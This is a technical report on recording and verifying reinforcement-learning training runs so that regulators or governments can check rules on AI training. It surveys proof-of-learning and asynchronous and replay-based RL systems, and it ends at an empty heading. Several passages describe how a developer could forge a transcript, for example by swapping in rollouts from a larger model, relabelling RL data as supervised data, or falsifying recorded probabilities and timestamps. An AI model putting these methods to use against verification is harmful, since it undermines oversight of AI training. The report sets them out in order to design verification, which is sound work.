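# Training transcripts for asynchronous and off-policy reinforcement learning

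## Training transcripts and the origin of reinforcement-learning data

A training transcript is a record of how a developer trained a machine-learning model, detailed enough for an outside party, called the verifier, to check. It includes copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from various points in training, the data used in each update of those weights, the settings, and the order of events. The verifier might be a regulator, or one government making sure that another keeps to an agreement. The rule being checked might limit the total computing power used in a training run, the kind of data, or the amount of a particular kind of training.

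In reinforcement learning, the model under training generates much of its own data, whereas the early proposals for checking transcripts assume a dataset that exists before training starts. A transcript therefore has to account for where the data came from, and in particular which version of the model generated them. Little published work addresses this problem directly. The relevant evidence comes from research on building reinforcement-learning systems and research on verifying training. There has been little debate between the two fields, so any answer rests partly on inference.

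### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. The developer trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in any situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A rollout, or trajectory, is a record of one episode or response, including its actions and its reward, a score for how well it went.

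Suppose a developer wants a small language model to get better at multiplication. The developer prompts it to calculate 17 × 6, and it writes four answers, two of which end in the correct result, 102. A reward checker, here a short program that compares each answer with the correct result, gives 1 to the correct answers and 0 to the others. (Much of the machine-learning literature also calls this program a "verifier", but this report uses that word only for the party that checks a transcript.) A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both are 0.5, so the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The training software then changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The changed model answers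 the next prompts, and the loop repeats. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this loop with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies the examples in advance.

Large systems divide the work between actors, which are processes that each run a copy of the policy to generate rollouts, and a learner, which is the process that computes the updates. After an update, the learner sends new weights to the actors. Each set of weights is a policy version, identified by a number and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes). Version 0 is the policy before the first update, version 1 is the policy after it, and so on.

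Learning is on-policy when the learner updates the same policy that generated the data, and off-policy when the two differ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the policy that generates the data the behaviour policy, and notes that off-policy methods can learn from any behaviour policy, including a human demonstrator. This flexibility is useful to engineers but awkward for a verifier, because the fact that a model learned from a batch is no evidence of who or what produced it.

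Two quantities describe how far apart the policies are. Policy lag, or staleness, is the number of updates between the version that generated a rollout and the version being trained on it. The importance ratio is the probability of an action under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If version 3 assigned the token "102" a probability of 0.30 when it generated the answer, and version 5 assigns the same token 0.36, then the lag is 2 and the ratio is 1.2. Many algorithms weight each token by this ratio and clip it, so that a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction the update would move it. At lag zero the ratio should be 1, but Gholipour and colleagues observe that the generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

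### Proof-of-learning

The idea of checking a training run from its recorded history comes from work on disputes over model ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a company could use such a record to show that it had trained a model someone else also claimed. A thief who copies the final weights does not have the record of the training that produced them, and forging a believable one should take at least as much computation as training the model. A model's owner could also use the record to check training outsourced to untrusted computers.

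The trainer stores the weights every k steps. For every step, it also stores the indices of the data points in the batch, a hash-based signature of those data points, and the settings, such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can have it timestamped.

The verifier begins with the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random values, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether they fit the declared distribution; if the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Next the verifier measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch (a full pass through the dataset), it picks the few intervals in which the weights moved furthest, because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, while a forger who skips computation has to cover the remaining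 distance somewhere. For each of these intervals, it loads the starting checkpoint, checks the declared batches against their signatures, carries out the k updates itself, and compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. In the image-classification runs of Jia and colleagues, an epoch had 390 steps, so checking one 12-step interval per epoch would mean rerunning about 3 per cent of the training.

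One might expect the verifier to demand exactly the same weights. It cannot, because two executions of the same steps on the same data do not give exactly the same result. Jia and colleagues write a training step as

W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(t) + z(t),

where W stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and z for random noise from the hardware and its low-level software. The noise in one step is tiny, but each step starts from the slightly altered result of the last, and the number of paths the training could take grows exponentially with its length. They measured the effect on a small image classifier, and expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently. When they reproduced one step at a time from the stored weights, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the entire run of 200 epochs from the same start,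 with the same data in the same order, it was 0.955: the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations lowered this to 0.569, at a large cost in speed and more than a percentage point of accuracy, and for a larger network it did not help at all.

The verifier therefore accepts an interval if its own result is within a threshold δ of the declared checkpoint. The threshold must be larger than the error from honest re-execution and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Longer intervals save storage but increase the re-execution error, so intervals must be short enough to leave room for such a threshold.

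A check that allows for noise in honest training also accepts forgeries that fall within the same tolerance, and other researchers soon published attacks that passed the original check. Later schemes changed how the verifier picks and compares updates. For example, the scheme in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of every update and re-executes a random sample.

### From ownership to rules on training

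Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using the same machinery to enforce rules on large training runs. The firmware of specialised chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the weights behind each logged hash. The transcript consists of the training data in order, a series of checkpoints, and the metadata needed to reproduce the run (settings, random seed and loss function). Once satisfied that the transcript is genuine, the verifier could use it to check the properties that the rules cover, such as total computing power, the presence of certain material in the data, and the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning. Rules could also combine properties, for example by capping benchmark performance for any model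 that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code.

This change of purpose makes the problem harder. A thief in an ownership dispute doesn't have the true training history and gains nothing from a forgery that takes more compute than honest training. But a developer who has broken a rule knows the true history and may be willing to double the compute to hide it. Shavit named the resulting problem "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" but left it unsolved. A solution would be a procedure that accepts true transcripts, takes little compute to run, and rejects any substantially different transcript that a cheat could construct within a very large compute budget.

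One promising defence was for the trainer to commit to the data before training by publishing a hash of it, so that any later change could be detected. In a known attack, someone who knows the current weights constructs batches whose gradients push them in any chosen direction, and so builds a false history that ends at the right final weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks this attack by computing the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so altering a single bit of the data changes both, and the trainer cannot know when choosing the data what the weights will be when each batch is used.

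Shavit writes that it is not obvious how to extend commitments to reinforcement learning, where nobody can know the training data ahead of time, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply there. A further difficulty is that the trainer holds the current weights when the data are generated, a situation the defence was meant to exclude.

Choi and colleagues extend their method to datasets that arrive one after another, with a fresh seed for each. As a partial remedy, a reinforcement-learning trainer could similarly publish a hash of every batch of rollouts before using it. This would prevent later editing, but it would not show that the model wrote the rollouts.

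### Two claims in one transcript

A reinforcement-learning transcript thus contains two claims, which neither Jia and colleagues nor Shavit had reason to separate. The update claim is that the new weights follow from the old weights, the declared batch and the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that common training algorithms carry from step to step. The provenance claim is about which policy generated the rollouts in that batch. Re-execution, as in proof-of-learning, tests only the update claim.

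In the multiplication example, the update claim can be true while the provenance claim is false. Suppose the developer secretly replaces the two correct answers with better ones from a larger model, then runs the update. A verifier who re-executes the update with the declared batch will get the declared weights, within the threshold, and won't detect the replacement. The reverse can happen if every declared rollout is genuine but the developer also trained on an extra batch that it left out of the record.

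The gap matters less with a fixed dataset. The data exist outside the run, the trainer can commit to them, and the verifier can inspect them for whatever the rule forbids. But training counts as reinforcement learning partly because of where its data come from. If a rule capped the share of reinforcement-learning steps, a developer over the cap could keep only the successful rollouts, record them in the transcript as a purchased collection of worked solutions, and train on them with the ordinary supervised loss. The computation would be the same as for solutions it had actually bought, so re-execution could not expose the false label. This case is an inference from how the schemes work, and neither paper discusses it.

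False information about the data's origin can also affect the update. If the algorithm uses importance ratios, their denominators are the tokens' probabilities under the behaviour policy. The actors usually record these probabilities when they generate the tokens. A verifier who trusts the recorded probabilities will reproduce the update correctly even if they are false.

How much a provenance claim asserts can vary, and three strengths are worth telling apart:

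1. The exact-version claim: version 1,000, with its particular hash, generated this rollout.
2. The bounded-lag claim: some version no more than a stated number of updates behind the current one generated it. If the learner is updating version 1,000 and the limit is 4, the source is one of the versions from 996 to 1,000.
3. The same-run claim: some version from this training run generated it, which at that point could be any from 0 to 1,000.

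The same-run claim is the weakest, but it rules out the larger model in the example above as the source of the rollouts. It would probably be enough for a rule that only counts reinforcement-learning steps. A bounded-lag claim also rules out old rollouts that the developer saved to reuse when convenient. Only an exact-version claim lets a verifier load a specific checkpoint and check whether it could plausibly have produced the rollout. Even then, the developer could have generated a thousand answers with the right version and declared only the eight it liked, so a truthful record of where the declared rollouts came from can still omit much of what the actors did.

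### When the step number is enough

In a synchronous run, the simplest arrangement, a verifier can identify the exact policy version behind each batch with almost no extra work. The actors generate a batch with the current version while the learner waits. The learner then makes one update and sends out the new weights, and the actors wait for these weights before starting the next batch. The table shows five updates of such a run beside a variant in which the learner splits each batch in two and makes an update with each half.

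| Update | Version being updated | Source of the data, one update per batch | Lag | Source of the data, two updates per batch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With one update per batch, the policy version that generated the data is always the version being updated. The transcript needs no separate entry for the generating version, because an update's position in the sequence identifies it. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents for long interactive tasks, notes that in this case, where the learner processes the whole batch in one pass and one update, the importance ratio is exactly 1 for every token.

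The variant on the right is still called synchronous because the learner waits for the actors each time, but its second update uses data from a policy the learner has already replaced. Developers accept this for speed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that long responses take a long time to generate however much hardware is available, so developers often collect one large batch and split it into several updates.

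The lag can be considerable. In an experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), the learner trained on each batch of 256 rollouts eight at a time, so the policy had already changed 31 times before the last of the 32 updates. Two runs that clipped the importance ratio did about as well as on-policy training, while runs that ignored the staleness, or used the ratio without clipping, lost 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points of accuracy. The test covered one small model, 80 steps and two random seeds, so it is weak evidence about large systems. It does suggest that a developer with a suitable correction may have no strong reason to avoid a lag of this size.

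Whether such training counts as off-policy depends on whether the unit is a round of data collection or a single update. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses rounds, treating a rollout as on-policy if the learner uses it in the round that produced it. All 32 updates would be on-policy by that definition, but only the first is if the unit is a single update. A rule requiring "on-policy data only" without naming the unit would invite disputes, as would a transcript that numbered its versions by round when the verifier required a number for each update.

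In the run with 32 updates per batch, version 0 generated the data for updates 1 to 32, version 32 generated the data for updates 33 to 64, and so on. A verifier who knows this schedule can still work out from the step number which version generated a batch. This does not work in an asynchronous pipeline, where actors keep generating data while the learner keeps updating. Update 5 might use some rollouts from version 4, some from version 2, and one long rollout that an actor began under version 1, and another run with the same settings might mix them differently. The trainer therefore has to record where the data came from, and the verifier needs a way to check that record.

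## How actors and learners come to use different policies

Developers let actors run with old weights because waiting leaves hardware idle. In game-playing systems, some games take longer than others to render a frame or restart, and if all the actors work in step, they have to wait for the slowest game. With language models, the delay usually comes from a long response. The designs for games came first and are simpler.

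### IMPALA

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a system in which many actors and a learner work at the same time without waiting for each other. Each actor repeats this cycle:

1. It copies the learner's latest weights.
2. It plays n steps of its game with that copy, which stays fixed throughout.
3. It puts the resulting trajectory in a queue. The trajectory consists of the states, actions and rewards, the action probabilities under the actor's policy at each step, and the memory that its network held at the start. (The network is an LSTM, a type that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.)
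4. It copies whatever weights the learner has by then and starts the next trajectory.

Meanwhile, the learner keeps updating its policy on batches of trajectories from the queue, with each batch collected from many actors. By the time the learner uses a trajectory, its policy may be several updates ahead of the actor's.

A trajectory here is a fixed number of steps, which may be only part of a game. Espeholt and colleagues write that the IMPALA actor copies new weights before every n-step trajectory, so a long game can contain several versions. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) instead says that IMPALA kept the weights constant for a whole episode. If the weights change during a game, the actor's memory at the start of the next trajectory would come from older weights than the ones it is now using. A similar problem occurs with language models.

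The learner has to allow for the lag. Besides the policy, it trains a value function V, which estimates the future reward from a given state. The rewards in the queue followed from the choices of the actor's old policy, μ, whereas the learner wants the value under its own policy, π. Espeholt and colleagues correct for this with a method called V-trace, which moves V(x_s), the value of the state at step s, towards the target

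v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (c_s · c_(s+1) ⋯ c_(t−1)) · ρ_t · [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)],

where the sum runs over the n steps from t = s to t = s + n − 1, and

ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t|x_t) / μ(a_t|x_t)),  c_i = min(c̄, π(a_i|x_i) / μ(a_i|x_i)).

The term in square brackets is how much better step t turned out than V predicted, where r_t is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. Both ρ and c are importance ratios with a ceiling. The factor ρ_t scales this difference according to how likely the learner's policy is to take the action at step t, and the product of the c terms determines how much of the difference reaches the earlier state.

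Suppose an action had probability 0.2 under the actor's policy and has probability 0.3 under the learner's. The ratio is 1.5, so ceilings of 1 reduce both ρ and c to 1. A second action, whose probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, keeps its ratio of 0.5. In a two-step game, the actor takes these actions in order and receives rewards of 0 and 1. There is no discount, and the value estimates are 0.4 for the first state and 0.5 for the second. The surprises are 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the target for the first state is 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With on-policy data the target would be 1, the total reward received. It is lower here because the learner's policy would take the second action only half as often as the actor's did.

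Espeholt and colleagues show that the ceiling ρ̄ determines which value function the method converges to. Without this ceiling, the method converges to the value function of the learner's policy. As ρ̄ approaches zero, the result approaches the value function of the actor's policy. The other ceiling, c̄, affects only the speed of convergence.

V-trace requires the actor's probabilities but not a version number, and the trajectory that Espeholt and colleagues describe does not include one. If the record listed 0.1 instead of 0.2 as the actor's probability for the winning move, the target would be 1 instead of 0.75.

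### Separate machines for language models

A reasoning model may write a few hundred tokens for one prompt and tens of thousands for another. In a synchronous system, most of the hardware sits idle while the last few responses finish. Developers therefore often put generation and training on separate machines and run them at the same time.

The mildest form of mismatch comes from a one-step overlap, which *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) uses to introduce its own system. The actors generate the first batch with version 0 of the policy. While the learner uses that batch to compute version 1, the actors generate the second batch, still with version 0. Each batch comes from a single version and the lag never exceeds one step, so the step number still identifies which version generated the batch.

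Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, gave up this regularity. Their actors never wait for a batch to finish, and the learner makes an update as soon as it has enough completed responses, whichever versions they came from. A controller limits the lag by refusing to start new responses unless

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η,

where N is the number of trajectories generated so far, B the batch size, i the current version and η the largest permitted lag (the brackets mean rounding down). Suppose B is 100, η is 4 and the learner has reached version 5. The controller will allow trajectories up to number 1,000. If the learner uses them in order, number 1,000 falls in the tenth batch, which updates version 9, so its lag is at most 4.

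A verifier applying this limit would need to know that Fu and colleagues measure lag in training steps, each of which splits the batch into four updates. Their setting for mathematics, a lag of 8 steps, is therefore a lag of 32 to 35 updates. The verifier would also need to know that the formula counts trajectories and does not measure the age of any particular one. If hundreds of other responses overtake a very slow one, its first tokens could be more than η versions old when it reaches the learner, though this is an inference from the formula. The learner prioritizes older trajectories, but that would help only once the slow response had finished.

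More recent systems also fill batches in roughly the order that responses finish. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), the learner takes the next B completed trajectories, which may come from several versions of the policy. *KV4-RL* (2026) generates more groups of responses than it needs, trains on the oldest completed ones and keeps the others for later. This order depends on the load on each machine and, for models that use tools, on the speed of the tools. According to *MOLT* (2026), one episode may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool. A fixed random seed therefore would not determine which responses enter a given batch.

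### Several versions in one response

In the cases described so far, a single policy version could still generate each response. In most of the recent systems described here, the actors load new weights while a response is unfinished, so more than one version can contribute to the same response.

When new weights arrive in AReaL, the actor interrupts every response in progress, loads the weights, and continues each response from the token where it stopped. PipelineRL changes weights even more often. Its actors run a short loop in which they send finished responses to the learner, start new prompts in their place, check for new weights, and generate the next tokens. The learner provides new weights after every update, so a long response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy, ordered from oldest to newest.

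Piché and colleagues calculate the maximum lag by dividing the time the longest response takes by the time an update takes, then rounding up. If the response takes ten minutes and an update takes two, the lag can reach 5 updates. In one of their runs, some tokens were more than 50,000 training samples old when the learner used them, or about 49 updates at their batch size of 1,024.

INTELLECT-3, an open model with 106 billion parameters, is a large-scale example. Senghaas and colleagues used 44 machines for generation and 16 for training, with eight GPUs each. A separate program, the orchestrator, sent rollouts to the learner and new weights to the actors. When new weights arrived, the actors paused, loaded them and continued their unfinished responses. When a group of responses finished, a new request replaced it. Each step took about 25 minutes and used 4,096 responses, 16 for each of 256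 prompts. The system discarded any response whose tokens came from more than eight policies, so at that pace a response could be in progress for three hours and still be kept.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) list trajectories from several policy versions among the main difficulties of asynchronous training in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used their method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives the policy version a token subscript because the version can change within a trajectory.

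Developers can avoid mixing policies within a response. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an actor that receives new weights finishes its current minibatch before loading them. If a minibatch consists of whole responses, each response then comes from one version of the weights.

A single response can mix tokens from different policies even without full asynchrony. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the same GPUs alternate between generation and training. When enough responses have finished, the system pauses the others, updates the policy and later resumes them under the new one. A response may then contain segments from many successive policies, although generation and training never overlap. Before resuming a response, the system deletes everything from the first point where the current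 policy's probabilities differ too much from the recorded ones. The actor generates a new continuation from there, and the deleted tokens never reach the learner.

The standard formulas assume that a single behaviour policy generated each response, but some responses have several source versions. Fu and colleagues prove that for any such response, there is a single policy that would have generated it in the same way. The proof uses the fact that a language model acts on the text so far, which gets longer with every token, so the same text never occurs twice in one response. A single policy can therefore act like version 5 on the texts before the first change of weights, like version 6 on those between the first and second changes, and so on.

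This justifies computing an importance ratio for each token, but a verifier can't load the combined policy, which exists only as a mathematical definition. That policy depends on the exact tokens at which the weights changed, so it differs between responses in the same batch if their weights changed at different points.

A transcript that gives one version number per response is incomplete if the weights change partway through the response. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a pipeline that tags each trajectory with the weight version that generated it but also updates weights mid-response, so a single tag can't identify both versions when a response spans an update. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) have the actor record the version and probability for every token.

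### Cached states after a weight change

Even a version number for every token may not be enough. To choose the next token, a language model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, computed for all the earlier tokens. Recomputing them for each new token would be very slow, so the generation software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. When the weights change in the middle of a response, the cache still holds results from the old weights, which the software can either recompute or keep.

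When new weights arrive, AReaL's actors discard the old cache and process the text so far with the new weights before continuing. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the same approach for a model that also carries a recurrent memory. With a fresh cache, the probabilities of the later tokens depend only on the new version and the text, so a verifier who has both can recompute them to within small numerical differences.

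PipelineRL, *Olmo 3* (2025) and Motif 3 keep the cache, so the new weights process each new token using results that the old weights computed for earlier tokens. No single stored version of the weights reproduces the resulting probabilities. If a verifier loaded version 6 and re-scored the second half of such a response in the usual way, it would also process the first half with version 6, which the actor never did.

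The verifier could still reproduce the mixture by switching versions at the same points. It would process the prompt and the first segment with version 5, keep the resulting cache, process the second segment with version 6, and so on. It needs every contributing version and the exact position of every switch. This procedure is an inference from how the caches work, though Piché and colleagues did something close to it for a different purpose.

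One experiment tested whether old caches do any harm. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every update of a 7-billion-parameter model, then imitated generation during training by moving to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens, up to a total lag of 32 checkpoints. They compared the resulting probabilities with those of the latest checkpoint, once with the old caches and once with recomputed ones. Keeping the old caches increased the divergence only slightly, and either way the mixed responses were closer to the latest policy than responses written entirely by an old one.

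This is a good reason to keep the cache, but the comparison measured an average difference between distributions, and individual responses may still differ when that average is small. The responses were also short, at most 2,048 tokens. *Arctic-SWE* notes that the finding concerns a model with standard attention on single-turn reasoning, and a change of weights may affect a recurrent memory differently.

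The most direct evidence of the behaviour policy is the probability that the actor's software computed for each token when choosing it. KV4-RL keeps these probabilities with the response, even if the policy is updated during generation or the response waits to be used. *FlashREINFORCE* warns that the learner cannot always recover them later, because of the mismatch between generation and training software.

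For the same reason, *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Di and Wu, 2026) divides the importance ratio into two factors. Suppose the actor's software gave a token a probability of 0.20 under version 5, the learner's software would have given it 0.21 under the same version, and the learner's current policy gives it 0.30. The total ratio of 1.5 is then the product of 1.05, from the difference in software, and about 1.43, from the updates since version 5. By the time the response reaches the learner, the learner has moved on from version 5, and Di and Wu report that practical asynchronous systems often no longer have what they need to compute the 0.21.

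Hou and colleagues do not use the middle number. Computing it for responses from many versions would require a long history of checkpoints, which they call infeasible in practice, so they use only the probabilities that the actors logged. They are concerned with the difficulty of using old checkpoints during training. Archiving checkpoints for later inspection would be a different and probably easier task, but their method does not require developers to keep old versions.

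### Lag during generation and lag in the queue

By the time the learner uses a token, the token may have aged in two ways. Li and colleagues separate them as follows. Let v_t be the version that generated token t, c the learner's version when the whole response was finished, and j the version that the learner is updating when it uses the response. The average lag of a response with T tokens is

(1/T) Σ (j − v_t) = (1/T) Σ (c − v_t) + (j − c).

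The first term on the right is the generation lag. It grows with the length of a response and with the number of updates the learner makes while the actor generates it. The second term is the waiting lag, which is the same for every token and grows by one with each update the learner makes before using the response.

The waiting lag and the generation lag have different causes. In runs where the actors produced more responses than the learner could use, Li and colleagues saw finished responses pile up and the waiting lag rise, while the generation lag remained fairly stable. Hou and colleagues point out that algorithms that compare responses to the same prompt, such as GRPO, also add to the waiting, because finished responses have to wait for the slowest one in their group.

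Waiting lag does not affect how a response was generated, so a verifier can establish it from a record of when the response was finished and when the learner used it. Establishing generation lag also requires a record of the sequence of weight changes inside the actor.

### A timeline with three actors

Suppose three actors each write one response to the same prompt at 60 tokens a minute, and the learner uses the three responses as one batch. The learner completes a new policy version every 10 minutes, from version 5 at minute 0 to version 8 at minute 30.

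- Actor A starts at minute 0 with version 5 and finishes at minute 8.
- Actor B starts at minute 5 with version 5. It loads version 6 at minute 10 and version 7 at minute 20, each time in the middle of its response, and finishes at minute 25.
- Actor C starts at minute 14 with version 6. Version 7 is ready at minute 20, but because of a slow connection actor C has not received it when it finishes at minute 22.

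The group is complete at minute 25. The learner is busy until minute 30 and then uses the batch to update version 8.

| Actor | Tokens from version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 | Learner's version at the finish | Average generation lag | Waiting lag | Average total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | – | – | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 600 | 300 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | – | 480 | – | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

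Responses B and C have the same average lag, but all of C's tokens are two versions old, while B's range from one to three. Which responses a limit of 2 removes therefore depends on what it limits. A limit on the average lag, as in Li and colleagues' definition, removes only A. A limit on the lag of the oldest token removes A and B. A limit on the number of policies that generated the response, as in INTELLECT-3, removes only B.

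The learner's log is not enough to identify which policy version generated each token. Going by that log, one would assume that actor C's last two minutes of tokens came from version 7. They actually came from version 6, but only a record from the actor shows this.

To reconstruct this batch and the update that follows, a transcript would need these facts:

1. For each version from 5 to 9, the hash of its weights and the time at which the learner completed it. For the update from version 8 to version 9, it also needs the weights themselves, the optimizer state and all settings, including the limits on importance ratios.
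2. For each actor, the time at which it finished loading each version, and the hash of the weights it loaded. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, the system converts the learner's weights to another layout before the actors load them. The actor's hash may then differ from the learner's even in an honest run, so the transcript must also specify the conversion.
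3. For each response, the prompt, the actor that wrote it, the tokens in order, and any text that came from a tool or another outside source.
4. The sampling settings, the random seed, and the generation software with its numerical formats. KV4-RL, for example, stores the cache in four-bit numbers, which can slightly change the probabilities.
5. The token at which each change of weights took effect, and whether the actor kept or recomputed the cache at that point.
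6. The probability of each token as the actor computed it.
7. The reward of each response and the version of the reward checker that gave it.
8. The times at which each response started, finished and reached the learner.
9. The order of the responses in the batch and the way the learner divided them into updates.
10. Any responses or parts of responses that the system discarded, with the reason.

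This list combines what the systems above record with what a verifier would need to follow the same path, and no source proposes it. A typical update does not use the source versions in its calculation, so re-executing the update from version 8 to version 9 would not test them.

The recorded times allow some consistency checks. If the transcript attributed a token from minute 15 to version 7, the verifier would know the transcript was wrong, because version 7 did not exist until minute 20. But if the developer attributed actor C's last two minutes to version 7 and changed the loading time to match, the times would be consistent, and the verifier would have to examine the tokens to find the error.

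## Replay buffers, self-play and leagues

In the systems described so far, finished rollouts wait in a queue until the learner uses them. Some systems instead have a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws batches at random. Drawing an item does not remove it, so the learner can use the same experience many times, long after the policy that generated it has been updated. It may also never use some of the experience.

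According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a buffer typically holds transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward, the next state and a marker for the end of an episode. None of these identifies the policy that chose the action. Developers use buffers to get more learning out of each piece of experience. A random draw from a large buffer also gives a more varied batch than the last few seconds of play, because neighbouring moments of a game are very similar.

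A short replay buffer keeps the data close to the current policy but makes the estimates noisier, while a long one averages over more data but can bias the result towards older policies (*Policy as Data*, 2026). *Policy as Data* also proposes a method that computes each new policy from an average of feedback on past ones, so old samples are part of the calculation, whereas most methods treat them as a problem to correct. A verifier who took a large policy lag as a sign of cheating would misjudge a run that uses this method.

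### Ape-X and R2D2

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, a system that learned to play Atari games. Its network uses Q-learning to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. An actor usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring.

In the main experiment, 360 actors sent about 12,500 transitions a second to a shared buffer that held roughly 2 million, so each transition stayed there for about 160 seconds. The learner made 19 updates a second, so by the time a transition left the buffer, the policy was about 3,000 updates ahead of the one that had generated it. Each update used 512 transitions, or about 9,700 a second in total. The learner therefore used each transition less than once on average, but it used some much more than others.

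It did so because every transition has a priority. The priority is the size of the network's error, meaning the gap between the reward it predicted and a better estimate based on what happened next. The learner draws transition k with probability

P(k) = p_k^α / Σ p_i^α,

where p_k is its priority, the sum runs over the whole buffer, and α was 0.6 in the Atari runs. Suppose a buffer holds four transitions, three with an error of 0.1 and one with an error of 3.2. The last has a 73 per cent chance of being the next one drawn, and the others have 9 per cent each. The learner draws it, updates the network and calculates a new priority. If the error has fallen to 0.1, all four transitions now have a 25 per cent chance. The buffer holds the same data as before, but the same random number may now select a different transition.

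To reproduce a draw, a verifier would need to know the exact contents of the buffer, every priority and the random number at that moment. Several details of Ape-X complicate this:

- The actor calculates a transition's first priority with its own, slightly old copy of the network. The priority thus also depends on a particular policy version.
- The learner fetches up to 16 batches in advance, so the priorities may have changed between the draw and the update.
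- In the Atari runs, the system removed the oldest transitions whenever the buffer was over its limit. In experiments with simulated robots, it removed transitions at random, preferring those with low priorities.
- If the machine that holds the buffer is interrupted, the system discards everything in it and the actors fill it again.

A simpler solution is to log which transitions the learner drew and the probability of each. Ape-X uses these probabilities to offset part of the bias from uneven drawing. Over the five days of an Atari run, the log would contain about 4 billion entries, or tens of gigabytes if each took a few bytes. With this log and the transitions themselves, a verifier could re-execute any update from the stored weights. However, the log would not show that the draw was random. To rule out that a developer chose the transitions by hand, the verifier would also need the priorities,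 which depend on all earlier updates and on the order in which data reached the buffer.

The behaviour policy is also harder to identify in Ape-X than in IMPALA. Each actor has its own ε, from 0.4 down to about 0.0007, so 360 actors with identical weights follow 360 different policies. Horgan and colleagues give every transition a key that records the actor and the step at which it occurred, but do not mention a version number for the weights. A verifier could use the key to find the actor's ε and, with a log of when that actor copied new weights, the version too.

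The learner does not need this information. Unlike IMPALA, Ape-X calculates its target from the rewards of three steps and the network's own estimate of what follows, without correcting for the policy that chose the actions. If a developer attributed a transition to the wrong policy, the calculation would be the same. Horgan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of correction could in theory harm the estimates, but Ape-X still had the highest median score in their comparison, 434 per cent on a scale adjusted for human performance, against 331 per cent for the next best system.

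The origin of the data still affects how well the model learns. In one test, 32 actors stored every transition eight times, so the buffer's contents were as recent as with 256 actors. The model performed worse than it did with 256 actors, which Horgan and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety. The two runs would look alike in a transcript that only counted transitions. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes from the research on such systems that the course of training depends partly on which actor writes to the buffer and when the learner uses the data.

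Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, extended this design to networks with a memory. Their agent, R2D2, stores sequences of steps instead of single transitions. A sequence may begin in the middle of a game, so the learner needs the contents of the network's memory at that point. According to *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework that includes a version of R2D2, the buffer stores this memory with the sequence, but the stored memory goes out of date as the weights change.

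R2D2 handles this with a "burn-in" period. If a sequence has 120 steps, the learner might run its current network over the first 40 to update the memory, without learning from them, and then learn from the other 80. The process still starts from the stored memory, so a verifier needs that memory to re-execute the update. Checking the memory itself would be much more work, because the verifier would have to run the actor's old weights from the beginning of the game to the start of the sequence, changing versions wherever the actor did. The sequences also overlap (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020, *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*), so one step of a game can appear in more than one entry.

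### Self-play and OpenAI Five

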